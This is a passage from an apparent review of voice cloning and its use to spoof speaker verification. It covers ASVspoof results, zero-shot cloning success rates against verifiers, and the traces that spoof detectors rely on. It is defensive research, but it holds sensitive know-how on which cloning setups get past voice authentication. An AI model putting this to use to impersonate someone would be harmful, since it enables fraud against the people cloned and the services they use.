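A new speaker's clone thus scored a little under halfway between "some other person of the same sex" and "the same person" for similarity. A clone can also sound natural without sounding like the target speaker. When the synthesiser trained on VCTK, which has only about 100 voices, cloned LibriSpeech speakers, its speech scored 4.28 for naturalness but only 1.82 for similarity.

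On VCTK, similarity scores rose from 2.85 with one second of reference speech to 3.31 with three, then stayed flat up to ten seconds. Jia and colleagues attribute the plateau to the embedding, whose 256 numbers can hold only limited information about a voice.

### An error rate that measures likeness

A separate speaker verification network also compared each clone with the enrolled voices of 21 real people. Matching a clone to the person it copied counted as correct, and matching it to anyone else counted as a false acceptance. A low equal error rate (EER) in this test means that the clones are close to their targets' voices and far from other people's. In an attack test, accepting a clone counts as an error, so a low EER means that the system usually rejects clones.

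The attack EER can change without the likeness EER changing. Suppose clones of a customer score 0.65 against her real voice and under 0.3 against other people's, while her own new recordings score 0.9. The likeness EER is zero because a threshold of 0.5 assigns every clone to the right person. The attack EER is also zero because a threshold of 0.8 rejects every clone and accepts her own recordings. If better clones also score 0.9 against her voice, the attack EER rises to about 50% and the likeness EER stays at zero.

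With the LibriSpeech synthesiser, the likeness EER depended heavily on the training of the speaker encoder. Real recordings of the same speakers gave 0.93%.

| Speakers used to train the encoder | Similarity MOS | Likeness EER |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.23 | 16.60% |
| 2,400 | 2.43 | 11.95% |
| 8,400 | 2.54 | 10.14% |
| 18,000 | 3.03 | 5.08% |

Likeness improved at every step, but the number of speakers is probably not the whole explanation. The smallest encoder produced embeddings of 64 numbers instead of 256, and the largest was trained on a private Google corpus quite unlike the public ones.

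In a final test, Jia and colleagues enrolled ten real people and their clones as 20 separate speakers. The EER was 2.86%. Clones had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with their target but above 0.7 with other clips from the same clone, so the network could nearly always tell the copy from the original. They conclude that nobody would confuse the clone with the real speaker. This is too strong a claim about security, because the test relied on having samples of the clone on file, while a bank has only samples of the customer's voice.

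### Fine-tuning

If developers have more than a few seconds of the target's speech, they can fine-tune a network trained on many speakers by continuing to train it on the target. This shifts the network's weights towards that voice, so 256 numbers no longer have to represent the whole voice. Jia and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the way to use longer recordings. It requires hundreds of extra training steps for each target and, for a text-to-speech network, usually transcripts as well.

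The gains increase gradually with the amount of speech from each person. In the vocoder experiment with ten new speakers, the pitch error fell from 70 cents to 63 with about 60 sentences per person, and to 46 with all 300 or so.

### Voice conversion

Voice conversion starts from somebody else's speech. Sisman, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges*, write the usual pipeline as

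Y = R(F(A(X)))

where X is the source recording. A analyses it into features such as a spectrogram, F maps those features towards the target speaker, and R, today usually a neural vocoder, turns them back into sound. If F works frame by frame, the output has as many frames as the input, so the target's voice comes out with the source speaker's timing.

Early systems learned F from parallel data, in which both people say the same sentences. Dynamic time warping stretches one recording to line up with the other, and the network learns to convert each frame into its counterpart. An attacker will rarely have recordings of the target saying the same sentences, so methods that don't need parallel data matter more for spoofing.

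One such method uses phonetic posteriorgrams. A speech recogniser converts the source recording into a sequence of speech sounds, and a network trained only on recordings of the target speaker turns any such sequence into speech in the target's voice. The two speakers therefore do not need to record the same sentences.

CycleGAN, which researchers first developed for images, trains two networks together. G converts the source speaker's frames x into the target's, and F, here the name of the second network, converts the target's frames y into the source's. Training penalises

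|F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

so a round trip should return the original. If G adds 3 and F subtracts 2, a value of 5 comes back as 6, and each term contributes 1. This preserves the words. It does nothing for the voice, since two networks that left everything unchanged would have no penalty at all. CycleGAN therefore also uses a discriminator on each side, which pushes converted speech to resemble real recordings of the intended speaker.

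Huang, Wu and colleagues note in *Refined WaveNet Vocoder for Variational Autoencoder Based Voice Conversion* that a WaveNet trained on natural features often produces speech that is lower in quality and less similar to the target speaker when it is given converted features. Tacotron 2 had the same problem with predicted spectrograms.

### Cloning Barack Obama from found recordings

The results so far come from clean or fairly clean corpora, but an impersonator is more likely to have video from the internet. In *Can we steal your vocal identity from the Internet?*, Lorenzo-Trueba, Fang and colleagues (2018) tried to clone Barack Obama's voice from 3 hours and 8 minutes of public speeches and interviews, mostly from YouTube. The speech averaged 17 decibels above the background noise, compared with 30 for VCTK.

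They first cleaned the recordings with an adversarial network trained on artificially degraded speech. Training it on added noise alone raised the signal-to-noise ratio to about 50 decibels, but listeners' rating of the speech quality fell from 3.58 to 2.73. A version trained on every kind of degradation reached only 38 decibels and kept quality at 3.41, while the rating for cleanliness rose from 2.42 to 3.40. They then built a text-to-speech system and a CycleGAN voice converter, which started from a woman's studio recordings. Both fed a WaveNet vocoder trained on the cleaned Obama speech. About 100 Japanese listeners rated the results:

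| Speech | Quality | Similarity to Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.40 | 4.70 |
| Real spectrograms through the vocoder | 2.45 | 2.99 |
| Voice conversion, three versions | 2.66 to 2.83 | 1.55 to 1.56 |
| Text-to-speech, three versions | 2.49 to 2.63 | 1.40 to 1.45 |

These clones failed. In the second row, the spectrograms came from Obama's real speech and only the vocoder was synthetic, yet similarity still dropped by 1.71 points, more than half of the total loss for either kind of clone. A vocoder can evidently make speech sound less like the speaker even when the spectrogram is real. The same WaveNet software had worked well on clean speech, so Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues suspect that the noisy training data caused the problem. Poor sound quality may also have lowered the listeners' similarity ratings, although they were told to ignore it.

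A standard spoof detector of the time also identified the converted and text-to-speech samples easily, with EERs between 0% and 2.3% across two training sets. The researchers concluded that found data was not yet good enough to make the next ASVspoof dataset.

### Cloning from a prompt

By 2026, systems could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, which earlier systems had failed to do with three hours. Most current systems continue a reference clip much as a language model continues a document. The model receives a transcript of the clip, the new text, and the clip itself as codec tokens or a similar compressed form, then generates the audio that follows. Recordings seldom change speaker in mid-sentence, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. Other systems take the clip without a transcript, and some still use an embedding. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) compares these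 methods within one model. Supplying the clip both as a reference and as audio to continue gave the highest similarity on all three test sets, 2 to 3 points out of 100 above continuation alone and 4 to 8 above the reference alone.

Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, trained their model on 6.1 million hours of speech, about 14,000 times as much as the LibriSpeech data used to train Google's earlier synthesiser. In the main stage of training, 90% of examples begin with a clip of 1 to 60 seconds from elsewhere in the same recording. The finished model can clone a voice from a clip or from an embedding of 192 numbers, and is small enough to generate speech in real time on a phone.

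Developers usually measure how similar a synthetic voice is to the target speaker's as the cosine between their speaker embeddings, times 100. Many use Seed-TTS-Eval, which, according to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), pairs 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese reference clips with new sentences. On the English part, *FireRedTTS3* (2026) lists 67.0 for F5-TTS and 72.0 for CosyVoice 3, two widely used open systems. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) gives 69.2 for its own model and 76.2 for ByteDance's Seed-TTS, and *PilotTTS* (2026) reports 81.5.

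Clark and colleagues ran a broader comparison with a different embedding network, so their numbers don't line up with those. It covers 35 languages of clean read speech and 20 of speech recorded in everyday conditions. The average weights each language set equally:

| Speech compared with the target | Clean | Everyday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of the target | 70.7 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
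| OmniVoice | 87.6 | 75.0 | 83.1 |
| VoxCPM2, with transcript | 86.2 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| ZONOS3-Mini, from an embedding | 83.4 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| ZONOS3-Mini, from a clip | 76.5 | 58.1 | 69.8 |

Several clones scored higher than the real person, but only on clean speech. On everyday recordings, none of the open systems reached real speech's score of 79.3.

A clone can score higher than the real speaker without sounding more like that person, because people sound different from one recording to the next and a clone can copy the particular clip it received. An early version of ZONOS3-Mini scored 58.0 against its reference clip and 52.2 against another recording of the same speaker. Developers also optimise for the measure. Clark and colleagues gave the final model a small training reward for similarity, computed with the same network used in the test, although the model had reached most of its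 score before that stage.

Human listeners are harder to convince. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips of American public figures to 1,290 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time for two real recordings of one person, 59% for a real recording and a clone made with Cartesia's Sonic 3, a commercial system, and 26% for two different people of similar background. The clone's rate was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same person. All 11 embedding models tested overstated the likeness of clones at high cosine scores, because listeners said "same" less often about synthetic speech than about real speech with the same score.

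### Accent and prosody

Voice cloning reproduced some accents poorly in 2018 and still does. Google's 2018 encoder was trained only on North American speakers, so some clones of British speakers had the wrong accent, and raters marked them down. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) cloned two Scottish and two Australian speakers with F5-TTS and MaskGCT and asked people from the same regions to compare the clones with real recordings. For accent, the Scottish clones averaged between 1.98 and 2.54 and the Australian ones between 2.81 and 3.16. A voice conversion system that rebuilt the Scots' own recordings scored 3.57 and 3.91, as one would expect if conversion keeps the accent of its source. An impersonator's own speech would be the source, so the accent would be wrong unless the impersonator and the target already shared one.

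Embeddings largely fail to detect the problem. In the Scottish and Australian test, their similarity scores had almost no correlation with listeners' judgements of who was speaking, although the test used only four voices. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, found something similar in Mandarin. They used ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice to clone 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard pronunciation, from about 20 seconds of speech each. After allowing for how much each person's real speech varied, the embeddings showed no difference between the groups. Listeners, however, rated the accented speakers' clones as less like the originals, clearly so for MiniMax and AnyVoice. They also found the clones easier to understand than the real people, especially for the accented speakers. The likely reason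 is that the systems shift unusual pronunciation towards the standard form.

*Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes how the accent of the reference clip carries over when a voice is cloned into another language, so developers have to trade off a native accent against similarity to the speaker.

Prosody, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech, is harder to copy because a short clip contains little of it. Jia and colleagues found that their clones lost some of each speaker's characteristic prosody and sometimes imitated the delivery of the reference clip instead. Newer systems can imitate a clip's delivery in detail. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of how people react to clones of their own voices, one participant had stumbled over some words in the sample, and the clone stumbled in the same way. Copying a stumble makes one sentence more convincing, but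 people don't repeat the same stumble in every sentence.

Standard measurements give developers little reason to improve how well synthetic speech copies a person's rhythm. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) found that speaker verification embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm, so they propose a separate score that compares the rhythm patterns of two speakers. *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS* (2025) reports that the usual measure of pitch error also ignores rhythm and loudness, and agrees only weakly with human ratings.

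## How spoofed speech gets past speaker verification

Speaker verification embeddings do not capture most errors of accent and rhythm, so a clone that would sound wrong to the customer's friends can still match the customer's stored voice. Developers who tune cloning systems for embedding similarity may also make them better at passing verification, because verification systems use essentially the same score to accept or reject callers.

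### What verification networks learn to ignore

A verification network learns by sorting recordings of thousands of people by speaker. It has to assign two recordings to the same person even if one was made on a phone in the street and the other on a laptop at home, so training rewards it for ignoring microphones, rooms and background noise. Jung and colleagues reinforced this by mixing noise and simulated echoes into the training recordings while keeping the speaker labels. The training recordings also all come from real people, so training doesn't reward the network for detecting signs of synthesis.

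The verifier in the 2019 ASVspoof challenge is an example of how these signs get lost. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) used an x-vector network, an early neural design for computing speaker embeddings, trained on speech from 7,325 people in the VoxCeleb collections.

1. Its input is a set of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a further compression of the mel spectrum, so many of a vocoder's mistakes never reach the network.
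2. After several layers that work frame by frame, the network takes the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the whole recording. At 100 frames a second, a 20-millisecond click in a four-second recording affects two or three of 400 frames, so it barely changes either.
3. A statistical model reduces the resulting 512 numbers to 200 and rescales them by how much they vary between recordings of the same person. Suppose one number changes by about 2 whenever a person switches microphones, and another by only 0.1. After rescaling, a difference of 2 in the first counts no more than a difference of 0.1 in the second. A vocoder that shifts the first number by 2 therefore has little effect on the score.

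Wang and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of these embeddings. On the map for replay attacks, genuine and replayed recordings overlapped completely. They explain that a replay differs from the original only in the traces of loudspeakers, microphones and rooms, which x-vectors suppress. On the map for text-to-speech (TTS) and voice conversion (VC), some attacks formed their own clusters, while others, including attacks that used WaveNet, WaveRNN and Griffin-Lim, overlapped with real speech.

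The embeddings therefore keep some traces of synthesis. However, the researchers prepared the maps with a transform that used each attack's label to separate the attacks. A verifier has no such labels and only measures how close a recording is to the customer's voice.

### Equal error rates for fakes

The equal error rate (EER) for fakes is measured with fakes of the customer in place of ordinary impostors. It is 50% when the verifier's scores for the fakes and the real recordings have the same distribution. A threshold that rejects 30% of the real recordings then also rejects 30% of the fakes and accepts the other 70%, so the two error rates are equal only when the threshold rejects half of each set. The EER rises above 50% when the fakes generally score higher than the real recordings.

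A modest EER can hide a high acceptance rate. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. Then

EER = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The 2019 verifier had an EER of 2.48% with ordinary impostors, which makes *d* 3.93 and puts the threshold halfway, 1.96 standard deviations below the customer's average. If the fakes average *d* standard deviations below the customer, that threshold accepts a share Φ(1.96 − d) of them. For four EERs from the 2019 tests, this gives:

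| EER for the fakes | Estimated share accepted at the ordinary threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.92% | 6% |
| 14.58% | 44% |
| 46.18% | 96% |
| 64.52% | over 99% |

A verifier with an equal error rate (EER) of 15% for fakes may accept nearly half of them, and one with an EER near 50% accepts almost all of them. These shares are approximate because actual verifier scores only roughly follow bell curves.

### The attacks in ASVspoof 2019

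The 2019 dataset uses 107 speakers from the VCTK collection, recorded in a chamber that absorbs most echoes. Universities and companies spent more than six months building 17 attack systems. They had 200 sentences from each target speaker, separate from those used for enrolment and testing.

The main test set has 48 target speakers, with 5,370 genuine recordings of them, 1,985 recordings of other people (ordinary impostors) and 63,882 fakes, or 4,914 per attack. Attacks A01 to A06 belong to a smaller development set with ten target speakers. A16 and A19 in the main set use the same methods as A04 and A06. The EER for ordinary impostors was 2.43% on the development set and 2.48% on the main set.

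| Attack | Type | Waveform generator | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A04, A16 | TTS | joins snippets of real recordings | 63.02%, 64.52% |
| A14 | TTS, then VC | STRAIGHT | 64.01% |
| A07 | TTS | WORLD, then a neural filter | 59.68% |
| A11 | TTS | Griffin-Lim | 59.64% |
| A15 | TTS, then VC | WaveNet | 58.85% |
| A10 | TTS | WaveRNN | 57.73% |
| A03 | TTS | WORLD | 56.94% |
| A13 | TTS, then VC | filters an existing waveform | 46.78% |
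| A12 | TTS | WaveNet | 46.18% |
| A08 | TTS | neural source-filter model | 40.39% |
| A01 | TTS | WaveNet | 24.52% |
| A05 | VC | WORLD | 21.90% |
| A02 | TTS | WORLD | 15.04% |
| A06, A19 | VC | filters the spectrum | 10.11%, 14.58% |
| A09 | TTS | Vocaine | 8.38% |
| A18 | VC | vocoder for cepstral coefficients | 7.35% |
| A17 | VC | filters an existing waveform | 3.92% |

Vocaine is a conventional vocoder like STRAIGHT and WORLD, and the neural source-filter model is a faster alternative to WaveNet.

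Seven of the 17 systems had an EER above 50%. The most successful system joins snippets of the target's recorded speech, so its output contains the real voice. The others probably succeed partly because a system trained on 200 sentences learns the speaker's typical voice. Enrolment also averages many recordings, so the fake may be closer to the stored average than a single real sentence is.

Voice conversion from human speech was the weakest kind of attack, with EERs between 3.92% and 21.90% across four systems. Three of them (A06, A17 and A18) keep the source speaker's residual, which is the signal left after removing the resonances of the vocal tract, and change the resonances, so part of the source speaker's voice probably remains in the output. Conversion from synthetic speech (A13, A14 and A15) was much more effective, but those systems also used different methods.

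Two of the weak systems were designed around speaker verification. A06's method was meant to make verifiers accept impostors more often, and A18 derived its conversion rule from i-vectors, the older kind of speaker embedding. Neither did well against x-vectors, so an attack designed around one verifier does not necessarily work on another.

### How much the vocoder matters

Three pairs of systems have the same or nearly the same first stages and different waveform generators, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the vocoder alone:

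| First stages | Conventional method | Neural vocoder |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Tacotron 2 with a speaker embedding | Griffin-Lim, 59.64% | WaveRNN, 57.73% |
| Commercial TTS, then conversion to the target | STRAIGHT, 64.01% | WaveNet, 58.85% |
| TTS with a recurrent network | WORLD, 15.04% | WaveNet, 24.52% |

The first pair is the cleanest comparison because only the last step differs. Both systems use the cloning system of Jia and colleagues as the front end. Replacing the neural vocoder with an algorithm from 1984 made the fakes slightly more successful, but the gap was only 1.9 percentage points with 48 target speakers and may be chance. In the other two pairs, the conventional vocoders also need the front end to predict how noisy the voice is in each frequency band, which WaveNet does not use. STRAIGHT beat WaveNet by 5.2 points, and WaveNet beat WORLD by 9.5, so neither kind of generator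 has a consistent advantage.

The first stages make a much bigger difference. Systems ending in WaveNet have EERs from 24.52% to 58.85%, and those ending in WORLD from 15.04% to 56.94%. All the WORLD figures and the lowest WaveNet figure come from the development set, but this explains little of the range, because the EERs of the two attacks that appear in both sets differ by only 1.5 and 4.5 points between sets.

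Griffin-Lim gets the magnitudes roughly right, and its errors are mainly in the phases. Listeners hear the phase errors, but the verifier uses only a summary of the magnitudes, so one would expect those errors to have little effect on it. Better vocoders help an attacker mainly against listeners and spoof detectors. The WaveRNN fakes were much harder for the detectors to catch than the Griffin-Lim ones.

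A12 takes the lengths of the speech sounds and the pitch from the networks of A09, then uses WaveNet to generate the waveform. Its EER is 46.18%, against 8.38% for A09. In A09, a separate network predicts the spectrum, and with it the timbre of the voice, before Vocaine generates the sound. A12 skips that step, so WaveNet has to produce the timbre from only linguistic features, the pitch and the target's identity. The 38-point gap therefore reflects the removal of that network as well as the change of vocoder. The results suggest that WaveNet can reproduce a speaker's timbre well enough to pass verification when trained on recordings of that speaker.

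### WaveNet samples that fooled nothing

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *Attacking Speaker Recognition with Deep Generative Models* (Cai, Doshi and Valle, 2018) tested speech from WaveNet and from SampleRNN, which also generates audio one sample at a time. The speaker recogniser assigned none of the generated clips to the intended person.

The recogniser was a small image-style network that sorted mel spectrograms into 102 speakers, plus an "other" class for environmental sounds. Unlike the usual verification system, it had no enrolment or threshold, so a fake succeeded only if the target speaker scored higher than every other class. The network classified about 85% of real test clips correctly.

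The make-up of the training data may also have made it harder for the synthetic speech to pass as the target speakers. A hundred of the speakers came from recorded telephone calls, one from VCTK and one from a set of audiobook recordings. The WaveNet samples imitated the VCTK speaker and the SampleRNN samples imitated the audiobook narrator. Each target was therefore the only speaker with that kind of recording, so the network could have learned to recognise the recording conditions instead of the voice. Synthetic speech that matched the voice but not quite the recording conditions would then fail to pass as the target.

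The WaveNet that Cai and colleagues used was probably weaker than Google's. They could not train one properly on a single speaker, so they used samples from pre-trained models conditioned on the speaker's identity, and downloaded others. They note that researchers outside Google had not replicated the original WaveNet results. The samples still sounded very similar to the real speaker in informal listening.

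Cai and colleagues had more success with an adversarial network that generated mel spectrograms of a target speaker. With ordinary training, 38% of the spectrograms were not classified as the target, and a modified method that also used other people's speech reduced this to 12%. But they gave the spectrograms directly to the recogniser, and a caller to a real service can only send audio, so the result shows a weakness in the network rather than a working attack.

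### Griffin-Lim fakes against two verifiers

Yuan and Duan (2019), in *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, tested verifiers more realistically, by giving them audio. Their system predicts a mel spectrogram from text and a speaker embedding, expands it to a full spectrogram with a second network, and converts that to audio with Griffin-Lim. They trained it on 108 VCTK speakers. For each test speaker, they enrolled three real recordings, then tested 20 real and 20 synthetic ones.

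The spoof rate is the share of fakes that a verifier accepts at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates on real speech are equal. In one study, the spoof rate averaged 54.69% for an i-vector verifier and 68.34% for GE2E, a neural verifier based on a Google design, across three versions of a text-to-speech system and three ways of splitting the speakers.

The i-vector figure is more informative because that verifier worked properly on real speech, with an EER of 1.75%. The GE2E verifier had an EER of 18.74%, which means it accepted almost one in five ordinary impostors. Yuan and Duan trained it on fewer than 100 people, while Google used 18,000. Yuan and Duan acknowledge that a better-trained version might resist the fakes better.

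Training the TTS system for longer raised the average spoof rate against the i-vector verifier from 37% for the least-trained version to 61% for the next and 66% for the one trained longest. Against GE2E, the rate rose only from 65% to 70%.

A spoof rate of 55% indicates a much weaker attack than the EERs of 46% to 60% in ASVspoof 2019. For one setting with a spoof rate of 57%, Yuan and Duan report that the i-vector verifier could reduce the rate to 10% by rejecting 15% of real recordings. The EER for those fakes must then lie between 10% and 15%, far below the 59.64% of Google's system, even though both used Griffin-Lim. The two tests used different verifiers and enrolled different amounts of speech, so the front end may not account for the entire difference.

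Cai and colleagues' zero, Yuan and Duan's 55% and the EERs of ASVspoof 2019 are compatible because the tests differed. Cai and colleagues used a classifier that may have relied on recording conditions, and their WaveNet samples came from poorly trained models. Yuan and Duan used a standard verifier and a reasonable cloning system. ASVspoof used stronger systems with 200 sentences from each target speaker.

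### Newer verifiers against older attacks

Speaker verification has improved since the x-vector, and newer systems are also somewhat better at rejecting fakes. Jung and colleagues tested eight verifiers on fakes from 29 attacks in the 2015 and 2019 ASVspoof datasets. The verifiers ranged from a pre-neural statistical model to a 2020s system that uses features from WavLM, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled speech.

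The average EER for fakes fell from 36.71% with the oldest verifier to 11.16% with the newest, although none of the systems had trained on spoofed speech. Verifiers that better model what makes a voice unique evidently also detect more of the flaws in an imitation. Over the same period, the EER for ordinary impostors fell from 13.00% to 0.60%. The newest verifier's EER is still about 19 times higher for fakes than for ordinary impostors, and Jung and colleagues consider an EER above 10% too high for practical use.

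The attacks also improved over time, with the average EER rising steadily by the year of the method. TTS attacks were harder to reject than VC attacks, and the hardest to reject were again the systems that join real recordings. The newest attacks in the study date from 2019, so the 11.16% is weak evidence of how WavLM-based verifiers handle current cloning systems.

Jung and colleagues also found higher EERs for attacks with neural vocoders than for attacks that use a neural network only to predict acoustic features. The vocoder may not explain this gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the 2019 x-vector results, the five systems with neural vocoders average 45.5% and the nine others average 37.4%. But two of those nine convert human speech, which none of the five do. The remaining seven average 44.4%, almost the same as the systems with neural vocoders.

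### The design of ASVspoof 5

The 2019 dataset may exaggerate the threat because both the customers' recordings and the attackers' training material are studio-quality, and an attacker would seldom have anything so clean. In the longer 2025 paper on the ASVspoof 5 dataset, Wang and colleagues note that clean material could inflate the damage to verifiers.

The fifth edition therefore uses recordings from LibriVox, a collection of free audiobooks that volunteers read at home on their own equipment. It has about 2,000 speakers, up from about 100. The verification part of the main test has 367 target speakers, each enrolled with one to three recordings, compared with 11 or 19 in 2019. Both real and fake speech pass through several kinds of compression used in phone and internet calls.

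The organisers gave the attackers three different amounts of speech from each target:

- **About 10 seconds from the same recording session as the enrolment speech.** This imitates an attacker who secretly records the customer using the verification system. The organisers expect it to be the worst case, because the microphone and room match.
- **About 30 seconds from other sessions,** as if from a few clips online.
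- **About 20 minutes from many sessions,** as if from a longer search.

The attacks themselves come from volunteer experts in speech synthesis. None of the 32 appears in more than one part of the dataset:

| Part | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Training (A01–A08) | three versions each of GlowTTS and GradTTS; FastPitch; VITS |
| Development (A09–A16) | ToucanTTS, alone and with HiFi-GAN; Tacotron 2; a system that joins recordings; YourTTS; the voice converters StarGANv2-VC and VAE-GAN; a converter based on speech recognition |
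| Main test (A17–A32) | ZMM-TTS; MaryTTS, which joins recordings; two more versions of ToucanTTS, one with BigVGAN; pre-trained YourTTS and XTTS; DiffVC; two converters based on speech recognition; seven attacks with adversarial filters |

Pre-trained YourTTS and XTTS work zero-shot, while the others mostly adapt to each speaker.

### Tuning attacks against stand-in systems

In earlier editions of ASVspoof, the organisers only checked that the finished fakes could fool a verifier. For ASVspoof 5, attackers could test and improve their systems before making the final fakes. According to Wang and colleagues, one group of contributors built TTS systems, and the organisers used the resulting fakes to train stand-in spoof detectors, alongside a stand-in verifier. A second group cloned a set of practice speakers, tested the clones against these stand-ins, and adjusted their systems. They then cloned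 a new set of speakers for the dataset itself.

Tuning an attack on a stand-in verifier imitates an attacker who cannot access the real verification system but can experiment on a similar one. The stand-in and the verifier in the main test compare embeddings differently, but both use ECAPA-TDNN, so an attack tuned on the first has a good chance of working on the second. A service with a very different verifier might be harder to attack this way, as the poor results of A06 and A18 in 2019 suggest.

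For seven of the attacks in the main test, the contributors also passed the spoofed speech through a filter optimised to mislead the spoof detector, the verifier or both. This made even the weakest attack, DiffVC, more effective.

The verifier's EER with ordinary impostors was about 5%, twice that of the 2019 verifier, probably because the recordings are noisier and compressed and there is less enrolment speech. Its EERs were much higher under the attacks, so poorer source recordings did not protect it. The result does not isolate the effect of recording quality, because the attackers also had newer cloning systems that they could tune, and the verifier had less speech per customer.

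### Current cloning systems and a single recording

In all these tests the attackers were specialists. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked in *From One Stolen Utterance* (2025) what someone without expertise could do. They assumed an attacker with one recording of the target, at most 15 seconds long, who uses an unmodified cloning system and does not adjust its output. The system also could not have been trained on the target's speech.

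The study used three TTS systems (XTTS, the commercial service ElevenLabs and an unofficial version of Microsoft's VALL-E X) and two voice converters (FreeVC and DDDM-VC). The targets included three open-source verifiers, each of which enrolled a speaker from about 30 seconds of audio. The study also covered commercial products and a bank's voice log-in, and used the voices of more than 7,000 people in total.

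The clones fooled the open-source verifiers in over 96% of attempts. Clones of women succeeded 3.2 percentage points more often than clones of men. The overall rate is close to the bell-curve estimate for the stronger ASVspoof 2019 attacks, which needed 200 sentences from each target. Attackers therefore no longer have much need for long recordings, at least against verifiers at their usual thresholds.

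### Stricter thresholds

A bank could respond to spoofing by requiring a higher score. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an ECAPA-TDNN network on VoxCeleb and tested it with a threshold that accepts only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, which is NIST's limit for biometrics.

They then cloned 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each. According to Hong and colleagues, a single consumer graphics card can train such a clone in under two hours. The verifier accepted between 43% and 83% of the fakes:

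| Cloning system | Type | Fakes accepted | Average cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | TTS | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | TTS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | VC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

A strict threshold evidently helps, since all three success rates are below the 96% in the single-recording study, but even the weakest attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. The threshold may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also differ in language, cloning systems and recording length.

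Raising the threshold enough to stop most Bert-VITS2 clones would also reject many real customers. Hong and colleagues put the typical similarity between two real recordings of the same person at 0.6 to 0.8, and the average clone scored 0.679, within that range. They do not report how many genuine recordings the verifier already rejected at the 0.01% setting, so it is hard to judge whether a service could use even that threshold.

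The abstract describes the verifiers at risk as commercial systems, but the researchers tested a network they had trained themselves. Its training data was VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews mostly in English, while the test speakers were reading aloud in Mandarin. A verifier trained on Mandarin might distinguish these speakers better and reject more of the clones. On the other hand, the attackers had no access to the verifier and did not tune their clones against it, whereas the contributors to ASVspoof 5 tuned theirs against stand-in verifiers.

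## Traces that vocoders leave and the detectors trained on them

Speaker verification networks learn to ignore small flaws in a recording, so a service needs a separate spoof detector to reject cloned voices. The detector can use any trace that synthesis leaves in the sound. Researchers have measured some of these traces in finished recordings and can explain where they come from, but the evidence for others is older or indirect.

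### Narrow peaks in the spectrum

The best-documented trace is a set of narrow peaks at fixed frequencies, produced by the vocoder's upsampling layers or its inverse Fourier transform. Liu and Liu predicted where these peaks would appear in speech from CosyVoice2, an open text-to-speech system. Its last step adds together frames of 16 samples that start 4 samples apart. Anything that is the same in every frame therefore repeats every 4 samples, which at 24,000 samples a second is a tone at 6,000 Hz. An earlier layer leaves a 2,000 Hz ripple in the frames, which can reappear at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. The average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings had narrow peaks near both frequencies.

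A detector can only use these peaks if the recording still contains them. The ASVspoof 2019 recordings have 16,000 samples a second, so they contain nothing above 8,000 Hz and lose the 10,000 Hz peak. A phone line with 8,000 samples a second removes both peaks. The peaks should also be weaker in speech from a WaveNet vocoder, because its upsampling layers don't produce the sound.

### Smoothed noise and phase errors

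Synthetic speech often has too little random detail, especially at high frequencies, where sounds such as "s" are mostly noise. One cause is that the network that predicts the spectrogram makes it smoother than a real one. Pons and colleagues describe how some upsampling layers also weaken the high frequencies. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, by Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), reviews studies of individual speech sounds. One found that vocoders such as HiFi-GAN smear the short bursts of "p" and "t" into a muffled sound. Another found that 23 recent speech generators reproduced nasals such as "m" and consonants such as "t" poorly, and traced those errors to the network that predicts the spectrogram. Oversmoothing is therefore well documented, but it is not purely a vocoder trace.

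*GRIDEX* (2026) marks suspicious regions of a spectrogram and explains them in words. Its explanations often mention oversmoothed noise and high-frequency copies, but this is weak evidence because the researchers prepared its training explanations using a list of known artefacts.

Phase errors are a plausible trace because a mel spectrogram contains no phase information, so the vocoder has to supply it. The clearest evidence seems to concern conventional vocoders. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, cite three studies from 2013 to 2015 that trained detectors to spot the phase distortion these vocoders leave. For newer systems, *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a detector with one small network for each of five artefacts,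 including degraded phase and narrow peaks. The researchers assume that these five cover many synthesis systems. They made the training examples of narrow peaks by adding one or two narrow resonances to speech, so the design depends on knowing the artefacts in advance.

### Unnatural silences

Fake recordings also tend to have less silence at the beginning and end. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues measured this in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021). Developers usually trim the silence from text-to-speech training data because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished systems produce little of it. Because this trace comes from data preparation, it would appear with any vocoder.

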